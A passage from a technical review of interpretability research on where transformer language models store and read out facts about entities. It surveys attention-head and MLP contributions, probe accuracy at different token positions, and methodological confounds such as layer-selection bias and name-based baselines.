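The heads still need the entity's vectors to be enriched first. When Geva and colleagues fed later attention layers an early version of these vectors, the extraction rate in GPT-2 fell by up to half. Using early versions of the other tokens' vectors did less harm. For those tokens, one layer of processing raised the rate from 0.05 to 0.59. This suggests that the relation tokens are ready to be read much earlier than the entity, which would explain the order of the two peaks.

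### Several contributions that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked at individual heads and found less selection than this account implies. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. The model's final scores are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so one can calculate how much each component adds to the score of "Italy" and divide a head's contribution among the tokens it attends to.

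This gave four kinds of contribution at the last prompt token:

- Subject heads get their support for the answer almost entirely from the entity, at least ten times as much as from the relation. They add facts about the Colosseum.
- Relation heads get theirs almost entirely from the relation, by the same margin. They add many countries, with no preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLPs add many possible answers to the question, again without favouring the right one.

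Excluding several components that lower the right answer's score, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18 percent of that score to subject heads, 24 percent to relation heads, 27 percent to mixed heads and 30 percent to MLPs. The model's ranking of outputs for the Colosseum prompt is consistent with this. "Italy" comes first and is the only one of the top three supported by both the subject and the relation, since it is a country connected to the Colosseum. "Albania", a country unrelated to the Colosseum, comes second, and "Rome", which is closely related to it but is not a country, comes third.

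They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six. One could memorise all the multiples of six, or one could add a point if the number is even, add another if it is divisible by three, and subtract 1.5. The total is positive only if both conditions hold, which means the number is a multiple of six.

The model relies on relation heads even though their contribution isn't specific to the entity. For country prompts, removing these heads' direct contribution to the output increased the model's loss by 710 percent, compared with 250 percent for subject heads. Chughtai and colleagues also swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, and on average the model was still as good at naming the right sport.

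Subject heads often transfer attributes other than the one requested. For example, some still add "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A few heads do vary with the attribute requested, including one in layer 17 that attends more to the entity when that attribute is a country or city. Geva and colleagues propose this kind of selection by attention weight, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all to do with countries, and consider it relatively unimportant in their examples. In this model, the relation therefore acts mostly by adding support for answers of the right type, and less by controlling which attributes are transferred from the entity.

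The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from one small model and from common attributes such as sports and countries, though Chughtai and colleagues also found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. They acknowledge that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy and that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

If contributions add up in this way, the vector at the last prompt token holds more than the answer. A probe might read Michael Jordan's sport from it even when the prompt asks for a country, so the probe's success would not show that the model was about to name a sport. The vector also holds much information about the question, which can make a probe look better than it is.

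Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes at the token just before the answer to tell five relations apart, with five examples of each. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention heads were right about 90 percent of the time in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the probes received only what each head had drawn from the final token of the first entity. That is still far above chance, perhaps because a person and a city tend to occur with different relations. An attribute probe trained on a mixture of relations could therefore rule out many wrong answers from the question alone.

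### Recall at the relation tokens

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that research on factual recall has paid too little attention to the relation. They added noise to the embeddings of the relation tokens, then restored the clean output of one MLP or attention layer at a time. Restoring a layer's output at the last relation token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. In both models, the gain at every other position was 0.06 points or less. The last relation token also gave the largest gain in Llama-2-7B, but it was only 0.06 points.

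They then adapted the attributes rate to relations, using a list of 200 possible answers for each relation. At the last relation token in GPT-2 XL, the share of these answers among the top 50 tokens rises until about layer 36 of 48. Cancelling the MLP updates at this token lowers this share much more than cancelling the attention updates does.

However, the last relation token in these prompts is also the last prompt token, like "by" in the running example. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about words such as "owned", and the last token's vector would matter most whether or not it had a special connection with the relation. They do show that MLPs at this token build up a range of plausible answers, as Chughtai and colleagues also found.

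Liu and colleagues go further and claim that the model extracts the right answer from this range. Their evidence includes a correlation of 0.97 between the rate and the answer's average rank in GPT-2 XL. But both improve through the layers, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

The editing experiments by Liu and colleagues are more informative about what the vector distinguishes. ROME, an established method for editing facts in a model, changes how an MLP responds to the vector at the final entity token. After a ROME edit that made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT-2 XL also gave Shanghai Shenhua as his club. When Liu and colleagues instead changed the response to the vector at the last relation token, the model still answered "FC Barcelona". Across 10,000 edits, the model still favored the original answer to unrelated questions about the same entity in 78.5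 percent of tests with their method, compared with 41.1 percent with ROME.

The new method had the opposite weakness. Without an added constraint to protect other entities, the model kept its original answer to the same question about someone else in only 35.1 percent of tests, compared with 76.0 percent for ROME. The vector at the entity token evidently separates Messi from other people better than it separates facts about Messi, while the vector at the last token separates the facts better than the people. These results don't show where the model stores a fact, because an edit can succeed in a place where the model doesn't normally store it.

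Testing whether recall happens at the relation tokens themselves requires prompts in which the relation ends before the last token. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) used 889 questions of the form "Mozart's mother is", where "mother" states the relation and "is" comes last. They traced which neurons in Llama-2-7B raise the answer's score, and from which positions. The contributions came from the entity, "mother" and "is", with those at the entity in lower layers. They concluded that the model retrieves facts about Mozart in layers 7 to 20 and combines them with the relation in layers 20 to 31.

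The vector at "Mozart's" is the same whether "mother" or "father" follows, so it cannot favour the parent the prompt asks for. Yu and colleagues compared the scores of the correct parent and the other parent at each layer. They found no useful difference at the entity, but at "mother" and "is" the correct parent began to score higher once the model had extracted facts about the entity. The token "mother" can thus hold the answer before the last token does. If the prompt then asks for the mother's spouse, this intermediate answer can interfere.

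Chughtai and colleagues found a similar case in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One of its heads reads only from the relation, "plays the sport of", yet adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. They suspected that another head had already carried the athlete's sport from the name to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the name, the head added the same set of sports for every athlete. The model therefore uses the copy of the sport at the relation token.

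How common such copies are is less clear. In their restoration experiments, Liu and colleagues found almost nothing at the earlier relation tokens, and in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, most of the influential features were at the entity and the last token. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference, because the requested attribute is clear once the model reads "mother" or "sport" but still unclear after "is" or "owned". In "Beats Music is owned by", the model could copy "Apple" to "owned", but none of these experiments shows that it does.

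### Prompts with several correct answers

The questions so far have each had one answer, but Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. To name a second Chinese city, a model has to recall cities in China and avoid repeating the first one it named.

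Yan and Jia projected the attention and MLP outputs at the last token onto the vocabulary. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the entity itself, for example "China". It also raised the answers' scores slightly, most visibly for cities and hardly at all for songs and films. MLPs then raised the scores of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given, and the MLPs lowered them further.

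This differs from the extraction events in GPT-2, where attention often delivers the finished attribute. Here attention seems to bring the entity's identity to the last token, and MLPs at that token supply much of the answer. The model could therefore still know the cities even if a probe fails to find them at "China". But the contrast with GPT-2 may be smaller than it looks, because the measure uses only the first token of each answer. For a song such as "Shape of You", that token is "Shape", which the entity's vector may not encode in a form that the output matrix can decode.

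Yan and Jia blocked the last token's attention to earlier answers in every layer and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. When the last token could attend to the earlier answer "Beijing", the MLPs lowered the score of "Beijing" and raised the scores of cities not yet named. The model evidently uses "Beijing" both to avoid repeating it and as a further source of information about Chinese cities.

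The last token can therefore carry information about "Beijing" because the model is suppressing that word. A linear probe can use a lowered score as easily as a raised one, so it might detect "Beijing" there without showing that the next word will be something else.

Yan and Jia used one prompt template for each model and dataset. They also warn that their method cannot cleanly separate recall from amplification. When an MLP at the last token promotes "Shanghai", it may be retrieving the city from its weights or strengthening a signal that attention brought from the name or from an earlier answer.

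## Accuracy and layer profile of probes at each position

Most studies probe the final entity token, so the evidence is strongest there. Few probe the relation tokens or the last prompt token, and those that do usually predict something other than an attribute of the entity. The studies use different tasks, models and scales, so a higher score at one position doesn't by itself mean that the position holds more information about the entity.

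### Places and dates at the final entity token

Gurnee and Tegmark ran about 187,000 names and headlines through the Llama-2 models, saved the last-token vectors, and trained ridge-regression probes on them. The probes predict latitude and longitude for places, year of death for historical figures, release date for songs, films and books, and publication date for New York Times headlines. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out items, at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

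| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

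The New York City probes do badly, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because most of the schools, churches and bridges in that dataset are obscure. Using a small neural network instead of a linear probe never raised $R^2$ by more than 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so the linear probes seem to miss little.

Accuracy plateaus around the middle of the network, at roughly layer 16 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 40 of 80 in the 70B model. Adding a question before the name, or a hint that the place is in the United States or New York, makes little difference, but adding ten random tokens there lowers accuracy markedly. Writing the name in capitals also lowers accuracy, though less, probably because the name is then harder for the model to assemble from its tokens. Comparisons between positions should therefore keep the text before the name the same.

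Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used the model's own answer as the label, whether or not it was correct. They asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and predicted the number it gave from the vector at the last token of the name, in a layer about 30 percent of the way through the model. They used 1,000 well-known entities for each property. $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for birth year, death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation. For birth year, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional vector were enough for an $R^2$ of 0.91. The predictions failed with shuffled labels or random vectors.

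A high $R^2$ at the name doesn't show how much the model has added to the words in it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, computed from the words it tends to appear near. The average of the vectors for the words in a name predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the set of word vectors. Llama-2 reaches 0.88 to 0.91 on the same places, so more than half of Llama-2's score is available from the words alone, without any knowledge of which place the name refers to.

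Much of the model's remaining advantage comes from identifying the entity. Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two people with the same name get different vectors. These did as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death. The result weakens the claim Barenholtz was targeting, that such probes reveal a model of the world. It matters less for where an attribute is readable, because Llama-2-7B receives only the name and has to identify the person from it. The probe shows that it has largely done so by the final entity token.

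The probes often recover only coarse information. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model the error was 0.071, but it rose to 0.164 for places in a country left out of the probe's training data. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz found that the models beat word vectors mostly by assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, neither the models' vectors nor the word vectors ordered the items well.

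### Linear maps from entity to attribute

Many attributes are names instead of numbers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map for each relation could turn the entity's vector into the model's answer. Let $s$ be the vector at the final entity token and $o$ the last-layer vector that produces the next word. They approximate

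$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is computed without training, as the average over eight example entities of the derivative $\partial o / \partial s$, which measures how the output vector responds to small changes at the name. The offset $b$ comes from the same examples, and $\beta$ corrects for the derivative's tendency to underestimate the size of the change. A map is "faithful" for a new entity if its top word, out of the whole vocabulary, matches the model's.

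In GPT-J, the maps were more than 60 percent faithful for almost half of the 47 relations tested. But for a company's chief executive, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6 percent at any layer, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The relations that fail most clearly have the names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

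The same unevenness appears in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found maps that were 87.5 percent faithful for a country's capital and 7.5 percent for a person's father. To explain the gap, they built a map using only the type of entity and the neutral prompt "is known for". The higher this map ranked the model's answer to a relation, the better the relation's own map tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The model readily associates a country with its capital but rarely associates a person with their father.

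Rohweder and colleagues also found that relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, did better than the neutral map predicted. The father, mother and chief executive relations, in which almost every entity has a different answer, did worse. Some good scores are less informative than they seem. For the university a person attended, the first token of the model's answer is "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can get those right without distinguishing one university from another.

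A failed map is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is missing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used many more examples to train linear probes that map the final entity token directly to the output matrix's vector for the answer's first token. Hernandez and colleagues had reported little success with that target. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the new probes ranked the right token first for 53 to 55 percent of the facts that each model could recall, across three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Always guessing the most common answer would score 14 to 18 percent.

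The two methods give different layer profiles. In *Geometric Factual Recall*, accuracy on T-REx peaks about 75 percent of the way through the network and dips slightly at the end. In GPT-J, the map for an athlete's sport works from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28 and then collapses. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the upper layers erase the attribute to make room for information about the next word.

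But their method would produce a collapse even if nothing were erased. Because $W$ is a derivative of the output, it shrinks towards zero once the later layers stop using the name's vector, whatever that vector still contains. Hernandez and colleagues also tried prompts without relation words, in which "Lionel Messi" comes directly before the sport, and the map kept improving up to the top layers. They take this as support for erasure, but in those prompts the final entity token is also the last prompt token, so at the final layer $s$ and $o$ are the same vector and a perfect linear map is trivial. Trained probes are a better guide to how many layers an attribute stays readable through, and they show at most a small decline.

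### Averaging or cleaning the entity's vectors

Reading only the last token of a name is a convention. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tested two alternatives in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. One averages the vectors of all the name's tokens. The other, called cleaning, passes the vector through a trained linear layer meant to strengthen the information that identifies the entity and remove the rest.

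They first tried to recover the full name from a single vector, by inserting it into a prompt that otherwise contained only a trained instruction vector and checking whether Phi-2 wrote the name. With the last token's vector from a middle layer, Phi-2 wrote about 64 percent of the names in a set of news articles. It reproduced only 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so the model handles names differently from other text. Both alternatives recovered more names than the raw last token. At the embedding layer, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the earlier tokens, averaging raised the share of names recovered from 33 to 51 percent.

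The ranking reversed for attributes. When Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 landmarks to predict each one's country, the raw last token gave the best results, and averaging and cleaning both made them worse. Other relations showed a similar pattern. This fits the view that the model adds most facts at the end of the name. The earlier tokens contribute spelling, which helps to reconstruct "Eiffel Tower" but not to predict France, and a cleaning layer trained to recover the spelling is not trained to preserve the country.

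*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes a similar comparison for concepts that a whole text expresses. In 8 of 12 comparisons, scoring the text at its last token was significantly better than averaging the scores of all tokens or taking the highest score, and it was never significantly worse. However, the study fitted its probe direction at the last token and then applied it to the other tokens, so the result shows that a direction learned at one position transfers poorly. A probe trained on all tokens might have done better.

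### Relation tokens and the last prompt token

The best-known results at later positions concern other labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, Popovič and Färber probed for relation type at the token just before the answer. Their probes scored 91 percent with the full output of the attention heads and 65 percent with only the part drawn from the entity. The lower score measures only what the heads carried over from the entity to that token, and the vector at the entity itself may contain more.

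Probe accuracy also depends on whether the heads are separated. A probe on the attention layer's combined output scored 87 percent in the same model, and summing everything the heads had drawn from the entity lowered the score from 65 to 60 percent. The choice of component can therefore change a result by several points even at the same position.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compare two positions, but their probe predicts whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory, rather than an entity's attribute. They gave three models Wikipedia passages followed by a cue such as "The country is called". In some prompts, the passage contained an answer that the model had failed to recall in earlier tests. In the others, they had removed the answer from the passage, so the model had to supply it from memory. The scores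 are macro-$F_1$, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over both classes.

| Model | $F_1$, first generated token | Layer with most weight | $F_1$, last token of the entity | Layer with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 0.919 | 16 | 0.948 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 0.922 | 19 | 0.958 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 0.912 | 21 | 0.935 | 18 |

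Brink and colleagues trained one probe on a weighted mixture of all layers. The layer numbers are the layers the probe weighted most, not the layers where accuracy peaked. This probe scored five to nine points higher than a probe on the final layer alone.

"Entity" also has a different meaning here. It refers to the name that the model generates as its answer, and the first generated token is almost always the first token of that name. The table therefore compares the beginning and end of an answer, and neither column describes the entity in a question or the last token of a prompt. The probe relies on earlier layers at the end of the name than at its beginning, which Brink and colleagues think may reflect a focus on the entity itself. This difference doesn't show that an entity's attributes become readable in earlier layers at its own name than at "by".

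### The same attribute at several positions

Few studies probe one attribute at several positions. Gurnee and Tegmark did so for headlines, probing for the publication date at the headline's last token and at a full stop added after it. The full stop gave notably better results. The gain can't come from having more of the headline to use, because the whole headline is available at both positions. However, a headline is not an entity, and its last word has no special role like that of the last word in a name.

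The most detailed comparison comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives six attributes, such as birth city and employer, in six sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li probed the word immediately before each attribute, such as "on" in "was born on", and tried at each position to predict all the attributes still to come.

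When the model had seen one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, a probe for the employer did no better than guessing until just before the employer's name. Its accuracy was 2.4 percent just before the person's field of study and 99.5 percent at the next position, just before the employer. The model had evidently learned to derive each attribute from the preceding text instead of from the person's name. Shuffling the sentences in training changed this. The table shows the percentage of employers that the probe got right.

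| Biographies per person in training | 1st position | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences in two shuffled orders | 61.6 | 70.1 | 77.3 | 84.7 | 91.9 | 99.9 |
| Same sentences in five shuffled orders | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Five differently worded versions, shuffled | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of the rise in the first row is an artefact, because the employer is more often the next attribute to be mentioned at later positions. It comes next in a sixth of the cases at the first position, half at the fifth and all at the sixth. Even if the probe is always right in those cases, its accuracy in the others rises from about 54 percent at the first position to 84 percent at the fifth. The attributes already mentioned must therefore be helping the model identify the employer.

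Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models a name with only markers before and after it, and probed the marker that follows. Accuracy there closely tracked how well the model could later learn to answer questions about people. They mention, without giving figures, that a probe for the birth date can improve after words such as "was born on". That would directly compare a name with its relation tokens. These results all come from the last layer, so they provide no layer profile. The probes were also not strictly linear, because they included a small trainable change to the embeddings.

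Bogdan and Lindsey found two copies of a character's trait in Qwen3-32B, one in the character's own description and one in the next, and the two are encoded differently. At the full stops of the descriptions, in layer 45 of 64, the probe weights for the current and previous characters were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.11$), so a probe trained only on a character's own sentences might miss the second copy. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except the first in the series. These traits come from the prompt, and facts that the model recalls from its weights may spread differently.

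### Why raw accuracies mislead

A probe that finds the owner at "by" in "Beats Music is owned by" may only be reading the word the model is about to write. A prompt about a different attribute can test this. After "Beats Music was launched in the year", the next word is a date, so a probe that still finds Apple at "year" has found the attribute and not the upcoming answer. This can happen because some attention heads carry attributes other than the one being queried.

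Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the correct attribute could be read at the entity token when the model was prompted to give a wrong answer. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was correct in 2 percent of these cases, while the linear map for capitals, applied to the last mention of "England", was correct in 54 percent. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly, the model was correct in 3 percent of cases and the linear map in 63 percent.

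Another way to keep the model's upcoming answer out of the vector being probed is to compute that vector before adding the question. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, took vectors from sentences alone and used them to predict how the model would answer a question about each sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked well for questions about a sentence's tense and whether it was true. The model was poor at recognising subjective statements, but probes on its middle layers could approximately predict its wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to label examples with the correct answer or the model's answer, because a probe can predict one well and the other badly.

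A probe at the entity token may be reading the name itself. An Italian surname suggests an Italian birthplace, and "Apple Watch" contains its maker's name. Testing on entities unseen in training is necessary to keep the probe from memorising them, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a new Italian surname still looks Italian. The probe's score has to beat a baseline that receives only the words of the name, such as Barenholtz's static vectors. The model's own embedding of the final token is too weak a baseline, because Pythia splits 97 percent of the names in Barenholtz's data into several tokens.

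Hewitt and Liang's check with random labels catches a different kind of error, leakage between the training and test sets. If the products in the two sets do not overlap, the probe should do no better than guessing on random labels. If it does better, information has leaked, for example because the same product appears in both sets under two names. The check is most useful for flexible probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its reasoning. A linear probe reached 32 percent, and an attention probe, which learns how to weigh different tokens, reached 88 percent. With random labels, the attention probe scored 28 percent, only 4 points below the linear probe's score on the real labels, so the linear probe had found almost nothing. The 88 percent also shows that a poor linear score doesn't mean the information is missing.

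The search for the best layer introduces another bias. Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is $p$ at every layer and that a researcher tests it on $n$ entities at $m$ combinations of layer and token. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be about

$$p + c_m \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 500$, the square root is about 0.02. Searching the 32 layers of one token ($c_{32} \approx 2.1$) inflates the score by about four points, and searching 32 layers at each of three relation tokens ($c_{96} \approx 2.5$) by about five. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the position with more candidates. Rohweder and colleagues, for example, chose among 36 settings using the same entities on which they report their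 scores, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish how well the maps would do on new ones. Barenholtz avoided the bias by choosing the layer on a separate part of the training data.

Prompts can also reveal the label. In Brink and colleagues' data, a classifier that saw only the passage text reached an $F_1$ of about 0.65 to 0.67, because passages about well-known facts use somewhat different words. When they put the right answer into an unrelated passage, their linear probe's score fell to 0.72, so some of its success came from detecting that the answer appeared in the prompt. Popovič and Färber's prompts show the whole sentence with blanks for the two entities, so they always include the wording that expresses the relation.

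Word order is another confound. If a probe does better at "by" than at "Music", the reason may be the token's position or that the model has already processed the relation. Reversing the order, as in "The company that owns Beats Music is", puts the relation before both "Music" and the final token. The nearest published check is Gurnee and Tegmark's test with a question before the name, which suggests that, for coordinates and dates at least, putting the question first adds little to probe accuracy at the entity token.

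### A comparison for one attribute

None of these studies applies all of these controls to one attribute, but an experiment that did would be small. It could use 2,500 products, each owned by one of 20 companies, with 1,500 for training, 500 for choosing the layer and 500 for the final test. The model should name each product's owner correctly when prompted, since a probe can't be expected to find facts that the model hasn't learned. Products whose names contain the owner's name should be excluded. Related products, such as the iPod Classic and the iPod Nano, should be in the same one of the three sets, so that the probe can't learn "iPod" in training and use it in the test.

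Three prompts cover the main comparisons.

| Prompt | Tokens to probe for the owner | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Beats Music is owned by | Music, owned, by | Compares positions when the prompt asks for the owner |
| Beats Music was launched in the year | launched, year | Tests whether later tokens hold the owner when the prompt asks for something else |
| The company that owns Beats Music is | Music, is | Compares positions when both come after the relation |

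The second prompt needs no separate probe at "Music", because the vector there is identical to the one in the first prompt at every layer. At each of the other tokens, the researcher trains a new logistic regression for every layer, with the same products and the same method for setting the penalty. Reusing the probe from "Music" at "by" could understate how well the owner can be read there, because the owner may be encoded along a different direction. The researcher chooses the layer for each token using the 500 products set aside for this, and uses only that layer in the final test. The full layer profile is still worth plotting, because two tokens with the same best score may reach it at very different depths.

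The results are easier to interpret alongside the scores of two other probes, one trained on the averaged word vectors of the product names and one trained on shuffled owners. To assess the difference between two positions, the researcher should resample the test products many times and recompute both scores on each sample. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares its readings this way and corrects for the number of comparisons. With 500 test products, a single accuracy of around 70 percent has a standard error of about two points, so a gap of one or two points would be weak evidence of a real difference.

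Suppose, with invented numbers, that probes for the owner score 30 percent on the word vectors, 80 percent at "Music" and 95 percent at "by". Accuracy is then highest at the last prompt token. If accuracy at "year" in the second prompt is 30 percent, the last token's advantage depends on the question, and the probe at "by" has probably been reading the answer the model is about to give. If accuracy at "year" is 75 percent, the model has carried the owner forward even though the question doesn't require it. If accuracy at "Music" rises from 80 to 95 percent when the relation comes first, the entity token was at a disadvantage in the first prompt because the question was not yet clear at that point.

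## What the end of a statement holds

In "Beats Music is owned by Apple.", the full stop is the first token after the whole claim, so its vector can include information from the entity, the relation and the stated owner. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that this makes it a natural place for a model to collect information about a sentence. Later tokens could then attend to that one position instead of to every word.

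### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour the "summarization motif". The paper studies how GPT-2 and Pythia models track whether a text is positive or negative. In one task, Pythia-2.8b is given a prompt saying that John hates parties, that Mark loves them, and that both have an invitation to a gala. The prompt ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "nervous" and "excited". Some important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" rather than the word "hates".

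Tigges and colleagues measured how much the commas mattered by patching in content from a prompt with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas. Patching the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the gap between the scores of the two answers by 75 percent. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 percent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 percent, so the commas supplied about as much of the information as the words before them.

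The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant phrase was further back in the text. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, then compared the effect of patching the full stop with the effect of patching the phrase before it. The ratio of the first effect to the second rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

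Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, and removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. They conclude that the commas account for nearly half of the effect. The commas' share is smaller when measured by the gap between the two answers' scores, which shrank by 71 percent with the direction removed from every token and by 18 percent with it removed only from the commas.

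Punctuation's position at the end of a clause may be only part of the explanation. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several language models to rebuild the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. This worked worst for nouns and best for punctuation and determiners such as "the", even though determiners don't complete a clause. Perhaps tokens with little content of their own leave more room for context, while a noun's vector fills up with information about the noun.

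Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted the punctuation from two benchmarks. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0 to 41.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8 to 35.9 percent on BABILong, which scatters facts through long texts. These drops are weak evidence that punctuation stores information, because text without punctuation is also harder to parse.

### Chicago and Toronto

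Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to find the vectors that determine whether Llama-2-13B labels a statement true or false. The first prompt begins with two labelled examples, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

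They patched vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time. After each replacement they measured

$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

The more a replacement raises this difference, the more the vector at that token and layer matters to the answer. Vectors in three places had a clear effect.

| Place in the prompt | What the vectors there probably hold |
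|---|---|
| "Chicago" (the entity) | The city's identity and facts about it |
| "Canada" and the full stop (the statement end) | Information about the whole statement |
| The last prompt token | The model's answer |

Direct evidence for the last row comes from Marks and Tegmark, who applied the output matrix to those vectors and found that the top tokens were words such as "true" and "TRUE". Their inputs include the end of a statement, unlike prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which stop before the claim is complete. At the full stop, the effect lasts until about layer 15 of 40.

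Marks and Tegmark suggest that the vectors at the end of a statement represent whether it is true. Patching alone can't establish this, because the vectors from the Toronto run might instead carry the city's name or its actual country, which the model would then compare with "Canada" at later tokens. Marks and Tegmark's probes and interventions provide better evidence.

### Properties of a claim and properties of an entity

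Chicago is in the United States regardless of the sentence it appears in, but whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true depends on both the city and the country named. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Chicago" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name Canada or the United States, so it can hold the city's country but not the truth of the statement.

This limit is exact in Marks and Tegmark's city dataset, which contains one true and one false statement for each city, with the same words before the country. A truth probe at the city's last token would receive the same vector for both statements and give both the same label, so it would score exactly 50 percent at every layer, however much information about the city the model encoded. A probe for the country could still do very well there, so failing to read truth at an entity is not evidence that the entity's attributes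 are missing.

This limit depends on word order. In "Canada contains the city of Chicago", the claim is complete at "Chicago", so the vector there could encode whether it is true. In the original order, "Canada" is the first token where a vector can encode this.

Marks and Tegmark nevertheless took their vectors from the full stop. When they plotted the vectors at the final word along the two directions of greatest variation, statements sometimes clustered by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a group whether they were true or false. The full stop is the same token in every statement, so using it avoids this source of variation. The clustering is mainly a problem for such plots, because a trained probe can ignore large differences that don't help predict its label.

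If some countries appeared mostly in true statements, a probe at the final word could also classify statements by country rather than by truth. To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark chose the countries for false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones.

### Truth probes at the full stop

For the probes, Marks and Tegmark gave the models each statement without the labelled examples, so the models were not prompted to judge whether it was true. The statements covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers, among other topics. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, true and false statements separated visibly within each of the purpose-built datasets.

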